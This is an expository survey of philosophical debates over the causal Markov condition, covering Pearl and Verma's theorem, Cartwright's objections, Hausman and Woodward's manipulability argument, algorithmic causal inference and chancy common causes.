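4. Hold the parents fixed. Only Uₓ can now make X vary, and learning about the non-descendants tells us nothing about Uₓ. So X is independent of its non-descendants given its parents.

Step 3 requires the error terms to be jointly independent, which is stronger than each pair being independent. Suppose two error terms are the results of two fair coin tosses, and a third records whether the coins match. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third. If each is the error term of a variable with no parents or children, the Markov condition fails, because it requires each variable to be independent of the other two together.

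Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science and a prominent critic of the condition, observes that an error term lumps together omitted causes, measurement errors and any real chance in how the effect comes about. Drouet, in *Is determinism more favorable than indeterminism for the causal Markov condition?*, separates these into several error terms per variable. The theorem allows the terms for one variable to depend on each other and requires only that the groups for different variables be independent.

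### Apparent chance and real chance

Few measured variables are exact functions of other measured variables. Spirtes and colleagues explain how the theorem could still apply to the rest through pseudo-indeterminism, in which a system looks chancy only because some of its causes have been left out. They illustrate this with a circuit element that puts current in an output wire if and only if both input wires carry current. The first input carries current half the time and the second 40 per cent of the time, independently. An investigator who cannot see the second input finds that the output carries current on 40 per cent of the occasions when the first input does, and never otherwise. The first input therefore appears to cause the output with a probability of .4, although the circuit is deterministic.

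A system is pseudo-indeterministic if adding certain variables would make it deterministic. No measured variable may cause an added one, no added variable may be a common cause of two measured ones, and the arrows among the measured variables must stay the same. If the added variables are also independent of one another, they serve as the theorem's error terms.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pearl holds that large-scale systems are deterministic. He treats the Markov condition as a test of whether a model includes enough variables for the omitted influences to be independent. Spirtes and colleagues allow for cases of real chance and assume that the same relations between causes and probabilities hold there too, except in some quantum systems.

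In 2005 the philosopher Daniel Steel argued that we need not simply assume the Markov condition for indeterministic systems. His example is a "quantum car", which has an irreducible probability of .85 of starting when the driver turns the key. Let K be 1 if the driver turns the key and 0 otherwise, and let U be 1 with probability .85 and 0 otherwise. The car starts if K × U is 1. U only represents the chance of starting, not an overlooked cause such as a damp spark plug. But the equation still has the form the proof requires, and the proof doesn't depend on what the error terms represent, so the Markov condition follows whenever the error terms are jointly independent.

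Drouet accepts the mathematics but disputes what Steel takes it to prove. The traditional result concerns exogenous variables, the variables in a graph that have no causes in it. Steel extends the term to variables like U, which correspond to nothing observable. His conclusion is false if "exogenous" is used in the traditional sense. In an example from Cartwright, a factory's chance process yields either both a chemical and a pollutant or neither. The only exogenous variable is whether the factory operates, so the exogenous variables are trivially independent, but this variable does not screen off the chemical from the pollutant.

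The dispute is partly about words, since Steel's theorem does not cover the factory either. Written his way, the factory has separate error terms for the chemical and the pollutant, and the two always have the same value. Chance therefore does not undermine the condition as long as it operates separately on each effect. Drouet finds one modest sense in which determinism still helps. If two systems differ only in that one contains real chance, that system has extra error terms, which must be independent of the other variables' error terms. The deterministic system meets the independence requirement whenever the chancy one does, but not vice versa.

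### The charge of circularity

With or without determinism, then, the argument depends on the error terms being independent. The usual defence is that the variables are causally sufficient, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this defence assumes something very close to the common cause principle.

Suppose a sufficient set includes X and Y, with error terms Uₓ and Uᵧ. A common cause of the error terms would also be a common cause of X and Y that the set omits, and if Uₓ caused Uᵧ, then Uₓ would itself be an omitted common cause. Sufficiency rules out both, so the error terms have no causal connection. To conclude that they are independent, we must also assume that variables with no causal connection are never correlated. That assumption is the first half of Reichenbach's principle, which the condition implies and which the theorem was supposed to help justify.

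The charge succeeds against anyone who offers the theorem as a proof that correlations always have causal explanations, but the theorem is still useful. The second half of Reichenbach's principle is that common causes screen off their effects from each other, and somebody could believe that every correlation has a causal source without believing this. The theorem shows that if causally unconnected influences are independent and each variable is a function of its causes, screening off follows for every variable in the graph. The independence must hold for groups of influences as well as pairs, as the matching coins show. The assumption that unconnected influences are independent remains unsupported.

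Spirtes and colleagues describe the assumption of independent errors as partly substantive and partly a convention about how to draw graphs. The substantive part is that causal connections produce statistical dependence. The convention is that if the exogenous variables are dependent, the graph is incomplete, and one looks for the missing arrow or common cause. This is sensible advice for a researcher, but it means that no dependence among the errors could count against the assumption.

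They defend the substantive part by appeal to experience. They write that electrical, mechanical and chemical devices all satisfy the condition, and that without it fault diagnosis would be impossible in car mechanics and digital circuit design. They challenge critics to produce large-scale systems that violate it, and a strong reason to expect violations in the natural and social systems that scientists study. The evidence is good for the systems it comes from, which people can run repeatedly and whose inputs they can set separately. An economy is not like this, and the independence of its omitted influences is much more of a guess.

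Cartwright also argues that causal sufficiency is hard to define if causes form a continuum. A sufficient set has to contain every common cause of its members. Any cause of a common cause is itself a common cause, so if causal processes are continuous, there are infinitely many common causes, and no researcher could list them all. Requiring only the last common cause before the influence divides may not solve the problem, because a continuum need not have a last member, just as there is no last number before 1.

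One could count a set of variables as sufficient once it includes a common cause late enough to make the remaining errors independent. But independence would then be part of the definition of sufficiency, so sufficiency would no longer be a reason to expect it. This is probably a small problem in practice, since little chance variation can enter between a late common cause and the point where its influence divides. It is a more serious problem for anyone who wants the theorem to explain why the condition is true.

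### Entropy and the direction of forks

Reichenbach hoped that physics would explain why unconnected things are independent. His model was the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of a closed system, roughly its disorder, can rise but never fall. If we find a closed system with low entropy, we infer that something outside it recently put it in that state. He proposed that a correlation needs an explanation in the same way.

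The comparison can be made precise using the entropy of a probability distribution, which is −Σ p log p, summed over the possible outcomes. For two events with fixed individual probabilities, the entropy of the joint distribution is highest when the events are independent. The two actors each fall ill with probability .17. The entropy of their joint distribution is about 1.26 bits, but it would be about 1.32 bits if their illnesses were independent. So the correlation resembles a state of low entropy, and we look to the past for what produced it.

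On this basis Reichenbach tied the direction of causation to the tendency of forks to open towards the future. A conjunctive fork consists of two correlated events and a third that meets his four conditions. The fork is open to the future if only an earlier event meets the conditions, open to the past if only a later event does, and closed if an earlier and a later event both do.

Paul Horwich objected that inferences to the past often have little to do with low entropy. A pile of rubble has higher entropy than the buildings that stood there, yet we infer a bombing from the rubble.

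Frank Arntzenius raised a more damaging objection from within classical mechanics, the theory that Reichenbach was relying on. In that theory the complete state of a closed system at one time fixes its state at every later time, and two different states never evolve into the same one. An event is a set of possible states. Over a week, the states in which the food is tainted evolve into another set of states, D. The system will be in D next week if and only if the food is tainted tonight. So D has the same probabilistic relations to the two illnesses as the tainted food does, and it screens one off from the other, although it comes after both. The same construction gives a later event that closes any fork that seems open to the future.

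One can reply that D is not a genuine event, because its states have nothing in common except their origin, whereas the states in which the food is tainted share an obvious feature. According to the encyclopedia, though, statistical mechanics gives no principled reason to expect that the earlier set of states will always be the one with a shared feature, and Arntzenius has a counterexample to one attempt to make the reply precise. His objection also bears on the Pearl and Verma theorem, because the recipe depends on determinism, which the theorem also assumes. In a deterministic world, an asymmetry between past and future must come from something other than the laws, and the obvious candidate is the independence of the influences that enter a system at the start.

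### Papineau's account of causation

The philosopher David Papineau makes the independence of the errors part of what causation is. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (2025), he abandons the view, which he had defended in 1992 and 2001, that causal structure is just patterns of correlation. He changed his mind because exact cancellation is possible, however unlikely, and when it happens the correlations don't match the causal structure.

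On his new theory, X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in a recursive structure of deterministic laws with independent error terms. "Recursive" means that one can put the laws in an order in which each quantity depends only on earlier ones and on its own error term. The independence of the errors is supposed to supply the direction that equations lack. Take the equation for soil moisture again, Z = X + Y + error, where rainfall X, irrigation Y and the error are independent and have variance 1. Someone could rearrange it to put moisture first:

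X = Z − (Y + error)

Y = Z − (X + error)

The rearranged equations are also true, but the terms in brackets now serve as the errors. Both terms contain the old error, and their correlation is .5. Only the original order has independent errors, so on Papineau's theory rain causes moisture and not the reverse.

He then derives the step from correlation to causation. Every quantity in such a structure is ultimately determined by a set of error terms. Because the error terms are independent, two quantities whose sets have no terms in common are also independent. So if two quantities are correlated, either they share an ancestor or one descends from the other, which is what the theory means by being causally linked. The mathematics is Pearl and Verma's, but the independence of the errors is no longer a further assumption about causes, because on this theory equations describe causation only if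 their errors are independent.

This avoids the circularity, but it makes it more important for Papineau to give some reason to think that structures of the right kind are common, since the derivation covers only quantities that belong to them. He draws his reason from thermodynamics, where standard explanations of why systems approach equilibrium also combine deterministic equations with probabilistically independent microscopic starting conditions. Since such processes are everywhere, he infers that laws with independent errors are too. The inference is plausible, though it rests on a resemblance between two sorts of structure. It also makes causation a large-scale phenomenon that does not appear in a purely microscopic description.

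Independent errors are also easier to obtain than the rearranged equations suggest. The errors are independent in the rival system where moisture causes irrigation and the two effects of rainfall on irrigation cancel. More generally, if any function is allowed, one can construct independent errors for the variables in any order. Papineau acknowledges that some recursive systems do not match the real causal order. He would exclude them because they are not genuinely lawlike, because they do not fit into larger systems of the same kind, or because they confuse large-scale quantities with microscopic ones.

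If all the variables are normally distributed, the rival system can also be fitted into a larger one, because the same construction works there. The last ground looks more promising, since the rival's error for irrigation, written in terms of the original system, is half the irrigation minus half the old error, which is hardly a microscopic influence. But the original errors can equally be written in terms of the rival's, so we can apply this test only if we already know which error terms stand for real influences. The remaining ground is lawlikeness, but Papineau is deliberately neutral about what laws are and postpones the detailed treatment to a forthcoming book. Until then, the direction of causation in his theory depends on more than the independence of the errors.

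### Description length in place of probability

All these arguments concern variables with probabilities, but people also infer causes from single objects. If two essays share long unusual passages, we conclude that one writer copied the other or that both copied a third writer. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) extend the theory to such cases in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* by measuring information without probabilities.

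They describe each object by a string of binary digits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. The information shared by two strings x and y is K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), the length saved by describing them together rather than separately. The strings count as independent if the shared information is close to zero. The algorithmic Markov condition is that, given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, its non-effects do not help to compress it further. Like the ordinary condition, it has an equivalent factorised form, in which the complexity of all the strings together equals the sum of the complexities of each string given the shortest description of its parents, up to a constant that does not depend on the strings.

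A resemblance calls for a causal explanation only if what the objects share is complex. Suppose two people each write down the same string of 1,000 binary digits. It would seem certain that they conferred, unless the digits were those of π. A very short program can print those digits, so the strings share little information and the two people may well have had the same idea independently.

Background knowledge matters in a similar way. The genomes of two unrelated people share much information because both are human. If we take a description of the human genome as given, only the similarities that remain are evidence of a closer relationship. Janzing and Schölkopf conclude that the existence of a causal link is always relative to some background.

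Janzing and Schölkopf derive the algorithmic Markov condition from a model based on structural equations. A short program computes each string from its parents and one additional input, which serves as the error term, and these inputs are jointly independent in the algorithmic sense. They then adapt Pearl's proof, which adds the error terms to the graph as variables, shows that the condition holds for the enlarged graph, and infers that it holds for the original.

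The derivation depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that a computer could simulate any real causal process, which rules out mechanisms that produce uncomputable relations between objects. The second is that the inputs are independent, which amounts to saying that the mechanisms behind different objects share no information. Janzing and Schölkopf see that the circularity charge applies here too. If the same complicated rule produced two objects, one would want to say that the two mechanisms must have a common origin, but that is the causal principle they are trying to derive. So they adopt the independence of mechanisms as a first principle, without argument.

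They gain a way to choose between graphs that entail the same independences. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) points out that the algorithmic condition alone cannot do this, because a description of two strings can be equally short whichever string it starts with. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore apply the independence of mechanisms to the probabilities themselves, and accept a graph only if the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of each variable's distribution given its parents.

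In their example, X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y follows a bell curve whose centre depends on X, so Y's overall distribution has two humps. If X causes Y, this needs no further explanation. If Y causes X, the probability of X given Y has to follow an S-shaped curve whose position and slope match the position, spacing and width of the humps. They reject this direction because such a match between the distribution of a cause and the mechanism that produces its effect would be an unexplained coincidence.

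Nobody can apply the rule exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Researchers use computable substitutes instead. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) reports that several researchers have claimed to recover the true graph by minimising such a substitute. The paper uses an upper bound on the complexity for a restricted class of programs. Janzing and Schölkopf leave open how much shared information is enough to reject a graph, and compare this choice to setting a significance threshold in a statistical test.

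## Does it follow from the idea that causes can be used to control their effects?

Pearl and Verma derive the causal Markov condition from independent error terms, but their theorem does not explain why the errors should be independent. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward look for a reason in the idea that causes can be used to control their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, it is common sense that if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way will change E. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), Hausman and Woodward argue that the condition is implicit in this idea, so rejecting the condition means rejecting the idea too.

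Manipulating C "in the right way" means intervening on it. An intervention sets one variable from outside, affects other variables only through that one, and is independent of their other causes. Pumping a barometer's mercury up or down is an intervention on the reading. A weather front that moves the mercury is not an intervention on the reading, because the front also affects storms in a way that doesn't go through the reading.

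### The argument, premise by premise

The barometer and the storm make a fork with two effects. Let Z be the fall in air pressure, X the drop in the mercury and Y the severity of the storm, with

X = Z + Uₓ

Y = Z + Uᵧ

Uₓ stands for things like leaks in the barometer's tube, and Uᵧ for things like moisture in the air. Z and the two error terms are independent, each with variance 1, so X and Y have a correlation of .5.

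The main premise is modularity, the assumption that each equation describes a separate mechanism. An intervention on X then replaces the equation for X and leaves the others unchanged. If someone sets the height of the mercury with a pump, the storm still depends only on the pressure and the moisture, so the chosen height does not affect the storm's severity. In general, if X does not cause Y, the two are independent whenever an intervention sets X.

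The argument also requires each variable to have an outside cause of its own. Even on days with the same air pressure, barometers give different readings because some of them leak. A leak acts on the mercury much as the pump does, and it could be connected to the weather only through the mercury.

Finally, Hausman and Woodward need a premise that connects interventions with the undisturbed system. Once we hold the pressure fixed, only leaks and similar causes can move the mercury. If these behave like interventions, the storm will not vary with the movements they produce, since it does not vary when we move the mercury with the pump. X and Y are therefore independent given Z, as the causal Markov condition requires.

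For any X and Y where X does not cause Y, the same argument we used for barometers would show that X and Y are independent given X's parents.

### Does every effect have its own handle?

Nancy Cartwright has attacked each step. In her first commentary (2002), reprinted as *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (2007), she rejects the claim that our concept of a causal law requires each effect to be separately manipulable. In *Modularity* (2001), she distinguishes two ways in which an effect could be separately manipulable. First, there might be another possible system in which the laws for that effect are different and all the other laws are the same. Second, the effect might have a cause of its own, within the system, that can move it to any value whatever values the other effects take.

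Cartwright's counterexample to the second kind of modularity is a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves, which pushes up the rack and also breaks the heating circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever and has to move with it, so Cartwright sees no way for any cause to move the rack alone. She adds that if modularity were part of causation, nobody could build a bomb that cannot be defused, or seal a mechanism in a vacuum so that no one can reach one part without disturbing the rest. Either such devices would be impossible or what happens inside them wouldn't be causation, and both conclusions seem absurd to her.

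Cartwright's carburettor example, in *Causation* (2004), concerns the first kind of modularity. In a carburettor, the petrol in the chamber depends on the airflow and on the petrol leaving a tube. The airflow depends on the air pressure in the chamber, which depends on the suction of the pistons and the throttle. Each of these laws also contains a quantity that depends on the shape of the chamber, so an engineer who changes the shape to alter one law alters the others too. Pearl illustrates modularity with a circuit in which each connection has its own physical mechanism, but Cartwright points out that separate mechanisms would waste space and materials in a carburettor, where good design makes one part do several jobs.

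Hausman replies that the causes people mention are only a small part of the complete cause. Any two effects will probably differ in some helping or disturbing factor, and that factor could be used to control one of them. The bolt that joins the rack to the lever is a possible example. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what makes this machine the one the laws describe, so it is not a cause operating within the machine. She adds that disturbing factors often break the relation between cause and effect altogether, but the factor needed is one that adds to or subtracts from the effect. If we count manufacturing faults as causes, we also have no guarantee that faults in different parts are independent.

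These examples are good evidence that not all causal systems are modular, but they are much weaker evidence against the causal Markov condition. If the lever exactly determines the states of the rack and the circuit, neither can vary while the lever is held fixed. Something that does not vary is independent of everything, so the toaster satisfies the condition without being modular. If crumbs sometimes make the rack stick, the rack can vary while the lever is fixed, but then the crumbs are a cause that it does not share with the circuit.

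Similarly, a little dirt in the carburettor's tube reduces the petrol coming out without anyone redesigning the chamber. Cartwright's second kind of modularity requires that the dirt be able to set the petrol flow to every possible value, but the derivation of the condition doesn't need this. It is enough that whatever makes the flow vary when its direct causes are fixed is unrelated to the other variables. So Hausman and Woodward could drop the claim that every effect can be controlled separately and keep only a claim about the variation that remains when an effect's direct causes are fixed.

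Pearl and the economist Stephen LeRoy defend modularity on different grounds. They think a causal law should determine unambiguously how much the effect would change if an intervention changed the cause by one unit, and without modularity that question may have no answer. Cartwright agrees that the question is sensible for modular systems, but she sees no reason to conclude that the laws of other systems are not causal. Some of the rival accounts of causation she surveys, such as those based on physical processes, do not require modularity. It is also hard to see why the existence of a causal connection between C and E should depend on how C comes about.

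### Using causes and testing for them

Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, makes a more basic complaint. Hausman and Woodward advertise their argument as starting from the fact that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. But modularity is a different claim. Compare:

- If X causes Y, then intervening on X changes Y.
- If intervening on X changes Y, then X causes Y.

The idea that causes can be used to control their effects means that if X causes Y, intervening on X can change Y. The argument depends on a different claim, which is used to test for causes: if intervening on X changes Y, then X causes Y. This is equivalent to saying that if X does not cause Y, intervening on X leaves Y unchanged. Neither the claim about control nor the claim about testing implies the other.

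In the cancelling system described earlier, rainfall affects irrigation by two routes that exactly offset each other. Rainfall causes irrigation, but intervening on rainfall alone does not change irrigation, so the claim about use fails unless we also hold soil moisture fixed. The claim about tests still holds. Cartwright is right that the argument's title is misleading, but Hausman and Woodward's premise is the claim about tests, which is, if anything, the safer of the two. Experimenters also rely on it when they conclude that a treatment works.

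Cartwright does not object in general to linking causes with action. In *Rabbit Hunting*, Glymour, one of her opponents, credits her with connecting causal relations to strategies of action as early as 1979. In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality* (2003), Cartwright also proves a version of the claim about tests for systems in which each effect is an exact linear function of its causes. An equation is invariant if it stays true when we replace the laws for any variable on its right-hand side with a law that sets that variable to some fixed value. She shows that a true equation states a causal law if and only if it is invariant.

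Suppose, for instance, that there are no error terms, so that X = Z and Y = Z. Then Y = X is also true, so the severity of the storm always equals the drop in the mercury. But this equation fails when someone sets the mercury with a pump, so it is not a causal law. Y = Z remains true whatever sets the pressure.

The theorem depends on six assumptions about causal systems. One, which Cartwright calls the generalised Reichenbach principle, is that quantities are functionally related only if the relation follows from causal laws. Without it, two quantities could vary together for no causal reason, even when one is set from outside, and we would wrongly conclude from the test that one causes the other. The assumption is close to the first half of Reichenbach's common cause principle, that every correlation has a causal source. So even the claim about tests, which seemed uncontroversial, relies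 on the kind of principle the argument is meant to support.

### From interventions to the undisturbed system

Modularity concerns what happens when someone intervenes, whereas the causal Markov condition concerns what happens when nobody does. The equations would stay the same even if leaks in barometers happened to be correlated with moisture in the air, so that Uₓ and Uᵧ had a correlation of .6, and nothing caused this correlation.

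| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of X and Y, undisturbed | .5 | .8 |
| Correlation of X and Y, with an intervention setting X | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation of X and Y, given Z | 0 | .6 |

Both systems are modular. In both, the pump has no influence on storms, since it replaces the leaks as well as the effect of the air pressure. But in the second system, the mercury and the storm remain correlated on days with the same pressure, so the condition is false. Modularity on its own therefore does not imply the condition. (Cartwright's best-known case, a factory whose chance process yields a chemical and a pollutant together, works in the same way.)

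Hausman and Woodward acknowledge that their 1999 essay had gaps. Cartwright had complained that it shifted without notice between different senses of "intervention" and "invariance". This matters here because a leak and a pump are interventions in different senses. The pump controls the mercury completely, whereas a leak adds to the effect of the air pressure. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) aim to reconstruct the central argument and to cast doubt on Cartwright's claim that chancy by-products typically violate the condition.

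Their companion paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), argues that violations of the condition conflict with two expectations implicit in thinking of causes as means of manipulation. One is that there are no spontaneous correlations, meaning correlations without a causal source. The other concerns how the dependences and independences that hold under intervention relate to those that hold without it.

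The system with correlated errors violates both expectations. The leaks are correlated with the moisture without any causal explanation, and the mercury is independent of storms when we set it, but not when we hold its causes fixed and leave it alone. If we found such a system, most of us would look for a hidden common cause, perhaps damp air that corrodes the seals. Finding one would restore the condition by showing that the original graph was not causally sufficient.

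It is less clear how much the manipulability idea contributes here. Anyone who plans an action has to assume that the action is not spontaneously correlated with the outcome. If the days on which we worked the pump tended to be stormy for no reason, we could not tell influence from coincidence. But this assumption covers only interventions, and the argument needs it to cover leaks, moisture and every other influence that the graph omits. Someone could be confident that their own choices are independent of the weather without having any opinion about whether leaks are. If we extend the assumption to all omitted influences, it becomes the first half of Reichenbach's principle, which the Pearl and Verma theorem also requires.

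Cartwright considers the new proof invalid too. In the reprint of *From metaphysics to method* (2007), she praises the attempt to connect what causation is with how we find out about it as "a model of the kind of thing we should be trying to do", but concludes that this connection does not exist.

Daniel Steel, who had defended the condition for indeterministic systems, agreed with her that the proof is invalid. Steel's *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) traces the problem to two features of how Hausman and Woodward state modularity. One is that their interventions are "arrow-breaking", meaning that an intervention on X, like the pump, removes the influence of X's usual causes. As the table illustrates, independence under such an intervention does not guarantee independence when the usual causes are at work and merely held fixed.

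The other feature is that modularity deals with variables two at a time, whereas the causal Markov condition requires each variable to be independent of all its non-effects taken together. Three causally unconnected variables that behave like the matching coins described earlier would pass Hausman and Woodward's test, because setting any one of them gives no information about either of the others, but they violate the condition. Steel also points out that Hausman and Woodward's conclusion is substantially weaker than the condition. If all the variables are jointly normal, the difference disappears, because a variable that is independent of each of several others is then independent of them as a group.

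Steel thinks that a reformulated modularity would make the argument valid, but he doubts that it would give substantially new insight into the basis of the condition. He seems to be right, because the reformulation has to require that the outside influences on X are independent of all X's non-effects together, while X's usual causes remain in place. That is very nearly step 3 in the proof of Pearl and Verma's theorem, where the error term for X is independent of X's parents and other non-descendants.

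The argument works with that premise added. Manipulability gives us a reason to accept the premise for systems whose parts people routinely adjust one at a time without finding unexplained correlations. It gives much less support when the system is an economy or the climate, and the same is true of the experience with devices that Spirtes and colleagues cite.

### Later assessments

Later work has tended to separate the theory of interventions from the theory of causation. Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, argues that interventionist theories fail as accounts of what causation is. He thinks part of them can explain why manipulating things teaches us about causes, but only if we read that part as a theory of intervention. On this reading, one can agree with Hausman and Woodward about experiments without expecting the causal Markov condition to follow.

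Woodward defines a direct cause by what happens under interventions. In *How Occam's Razor Provides a Neat Definition of Direct Causation* (2014), Gebharter and Schurz show that causal minimality implies this definition if suitable intervention variables exist and the causal Markov condition holds. They therefore assume the Markov condition and do not derive it.

*Axiomatization of Interventional Probability Distributions* (2023) comes closer to what Hausman and Woodward wanted. It builds the causal graph from the probabilities that result from intervening on single variables, whereas the usual approach starts with a "true causal graph" and asks what would happen under interventions. It then gives axioms under which the probabilities without intervention have the Markov property relative to that graph. Some of the axioms have to connect the undisturbed system with the system under intervention,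 since the two forks in the table respond identically when someone sets X or Y and differ only when nobody does. The derivation is sound, but whether real systems satisfy the axioms is a separate question, as it was with independent errors.

### Testing without the condition

Hausman and Woodward might retreat to the claim that we could not test causal hypotheses unless the condition held. Cartwright's third objection is that the kind of testability they require is easy to achieve without it. In the fork with correlated errors, for example, the condition fails, but anyone with a pump can still discover that the mercury does not cause storms. As Cartwright notes, properly formulated tests based on interventions still give correct verdicts about individual causal claims in linear systems whose errors are correlated. The disadvantage of these tests is that recognising the right kind of variation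 takes a good deal of prior causal knowledge, more than methods based on independences need.

We can also test a cause without a perfectly clean intervention. Cartwright considers a factor that affects the outcome both through the cause we want to test and by other routes. The change in the outcome divided by the change in the cause is then c + A, where c is the effect of the cause and A is the contribution of the other routes. In a modular system we can choose a factor for which A is zero, but we have to know that it is zero. Any other known value of A would do equally well, because we could subtract it.

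Her example is the placebo effect. Giving people a medicine puts it into their bodies and also makes them feel cared for and hopeful. Suppose that 40 per cent of untreated patients recover, 50 per cent of those who take a dummy pill and 65 per cent of those who take the medicine. The total effect of treatment is 25 percentage points, of which 10 come from the psychological route, so the medicine itself contributes 15 if the two effects simply add. Researchers use the dummy pill to balance out the psychological route, rather than looking for a way to give the medicine that has no psychological effect. This is a strong reply to the claim that experiments presuppose modularity, since medical researchers work this way all the time.

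### Do randomised trials already assume the condition?

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines give a simpler argument, based on experiments. They write that an instance of the causal Markov condition "is the foundation of the theory of randomized experiments". If they are right, scientists who trust randomised trials already accept the condition in at least one kind of case.

A drug that does nothing can appear to help if the severity of the illness affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. For example, half the patients might have a mild illness, from which 80 per cent recover, and half a severe one, from which 40 per cent recover. If patients choose for themselves, and three-quarters of the mild cases but a quarter of the severe ones take the drug, then three-quarters of those who take it are mild cases. Of those who take it, 70 per cent recover (.75 × .8 + .25 × .4), compared with 50 per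 cent of those who don't (.25 × .8 + .75 × .4).

Now suppose a coin toss decides who takes the drug. In a large trial, each group will contain about as many mild cases as severe ones, so if the drug has no effect, about 60 per cent of each group will recover. If 70 per cent recover with the drug and 60 per cent without it, and the trial is too large for the difference to be luck, we conclude that the drug works.

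The causal Markov condition implies that the drug causes recovery. The coin toss is the only cause of who takes the drug, so recovery does not cause drug-taking and the two have no common cause. If the drug did not cause recovery either, the condition would require drug-taking and recovery to be independent, but they are dependent.

Cartwright denies that randomised trials depend on the condition. She says that the arguments justifying them do not assume that the population satisfies it, and that one can prove from weaker assumptions that an ideal trial gives correct results in typical cases where it fails. Suppose a drug works by a single chance event, which causes both a cure and a rash 60 per cent of the time and neither otherwise, and that without the drug nobody is cured or gets a rash. Among patients who take the drug, cure and rash always occur together, although neither causes the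 other. Taking the drug therefore does not screen them off from each other, and the condition is false of this population. The trial still gives a rate of 60 per cent in one group and zero in the other for both cure and rash, which correctly shows that the drug causes each of them. The trial gives the right result because it only compares the two groups and does not rely on independence within them.

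The example shows that a trial does not need the whole condition. It does not refute what Spirtes and colleagues claimed, because the trial still relies on the coin toss being independent of how ill the patients are. Cartwright could reply that this independence is part of what it means for a randomisation to succeed. But then we need some reason to think that a given randomisation has succeeded, and the natural reason is that coin tosses have no causal connection with the severity of anyone's illness. Inferring independence from the absence of a causal connection is an instance of the condition.

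This is an undemanding instance of the condition, however. It involves no screening off, only the independence of causally unconnected things, and people chose coins because long experience shows that coin tosses are unrelated to almost everything. Researchers can also partly check this independence by comparing the ages and symptoms of the two groups before treatment begins. Someone who accepts the condition for coins need not accept it for the omitted causes of smoking or rainfall, on which inferences from non-experimental data depend.

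## Can a cause that works by chance violate the condition?

Both Pearl and Verma's theorem and Hausman and Woodward's argument require the leftover influences on different variables to be unrelated. In Cartwright's factory example, a single chance event determines two effects. A city buys a chemical for its sewage plant from two factories, Clean/Green on some days and Cheap-but-Dirty on others. Cheap-but-Dirty uses a genuinely chancy process that yields the chemical on 80 per cent of the days it runs, and it releases a pollutant on those days and no others.

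Given that the process runs, the chemical, the pollutant, and the two together each have probability .8. If the process screened off one substance from the other, the two together would have probability .8 × .8, or .64. In the story neither substance causes the other, and the process is their only common cause, so the causal Markov condition fails.

Cartwright adds that the city wants to know which firm to sue, and that Cheap-but-Dirty defends itself with the condition. The firm argues that if its process caused both the chemical and the pollutant, they would be independent given the process. It concludes that, since they are not, the use of the chemical in the sewage plant must cause the pollution. Glymour replies that the condition does not support this defence, because if the factory affected pollution only through the chemical, pollution would be just as likely on days when Clean/Green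 supplied the chemical, and it is not. He is right about the firm's argument, but the condition still misleads the city. The chemical and the pollutant remain dependent even for a fixed choice of factory, so an investigator who trusts the condition has to conclude, falsely in this story, that one causes the other or that they share some further cause.

### Why no earlier event helps

A cause can work by chance without violating the condition. The tainted food in the theatre troupe also worked by chance, but it affected each actor independently, so it screened off one illness from the other.

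Suppose that some earlier state screens off the chemical from the pollutant, and that given this state the chemical appears with probability p. The pollutant appears exactly when the chemical does, so the pollutant also has probability p, as does the appearance of both. Screening off requires the probability of both to equal the product of their separate probabilities, so p = p × p, which is true only if p is 0 or 1. The earlier state must therefore determine whether the chemical and pollutant appear. If the process is irreducibly chancy, no earlier state does that, however precisely we describe the temperature of the vats or the purity of the ingredients.

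The algebra depends on the perfect correlation between the two effects. San Pedro and Suárez (2008), in *The Principle of Common Cause and Indeterminism*, use this to limit Cartwright's conclusion. They imagine an atom that breaks into three fragments. Conservation of momentum constrains the fragments, but the path of one does not fix the path of another, so a cause that works by chance could still screen off the fragments in each pair from each other. This helps Reichenbach's principle, which takes effects two at a time, more than the causal Markov condition. The momentum of any two fragments together fixes that of the third, so the condition fails here as it does for the matching coins.

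### Interactive forks and conservation laws

Salmon had already used the term "interactive forks" for common causes whose effects remain correlated given the cause, in contrast to Reichenbach's conjunctive forks. His best-known example is a pool shot. A novice has an even chance of sinking the eight ball in one corner pocket, and the balls lie so that if it drops, the cue ball will almost certainly drop into the other corner. Given that the player attempts the shot, each ball drops about half the time, and both drop about half the time, rather than the quarter expected if the two were independent.

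The pool shot is not a counterexample, because "the player attempts the shot" is only a crude description of the cause. The exact speed and angle at which the balls collide determine where both balls go, and so screen off one ball's path from the other's. A counterexample would need a cause that has no finer description.

Conservation laws seem to provide a way for a cause that works by chance to violate the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case, which it attributes to Salmon and the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, in which a 2 kg brick falls on a hard peak and breaks in two at a point that nothing earlier determines. One piece weighs 1.2 kg if and only if the other weighs .8 kg. If this split has probability .1, the two weights occur together with probability .1, whereas screening off would require .1 × .1 = .01.

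The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the example of an atom that, when struck by a particle, emits two particles in opposite directions along one of two possible lines. Each line has probability ½. By conservation of momentum, the direction of one particle fixes that of the other, so the joint probability is ½, not the ¼ it would be if the directions were independent. Van Fraassen took such cases to count against Reichenbach's principle as a whole. A screening-off cause of a perfect correlation must be deterministic, so requiring such a cause for every correlation in effect rules out real chance.

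San Pedro and Suárez think he gives up too much. They separate the claim that every such correlation has a common cause from the claim that the common cause screens off its effects from each other. The struck atom is a counterexample only to the second claim, because the collision is a common cause of both emissions. Cartwright also takes this view, and proposes a weaker probabilistic criterion for common causes that produce their effects in pairs. But a researcher who keeps only the first claim can no longer reject a proposed common cause for failing to screen off its effects.

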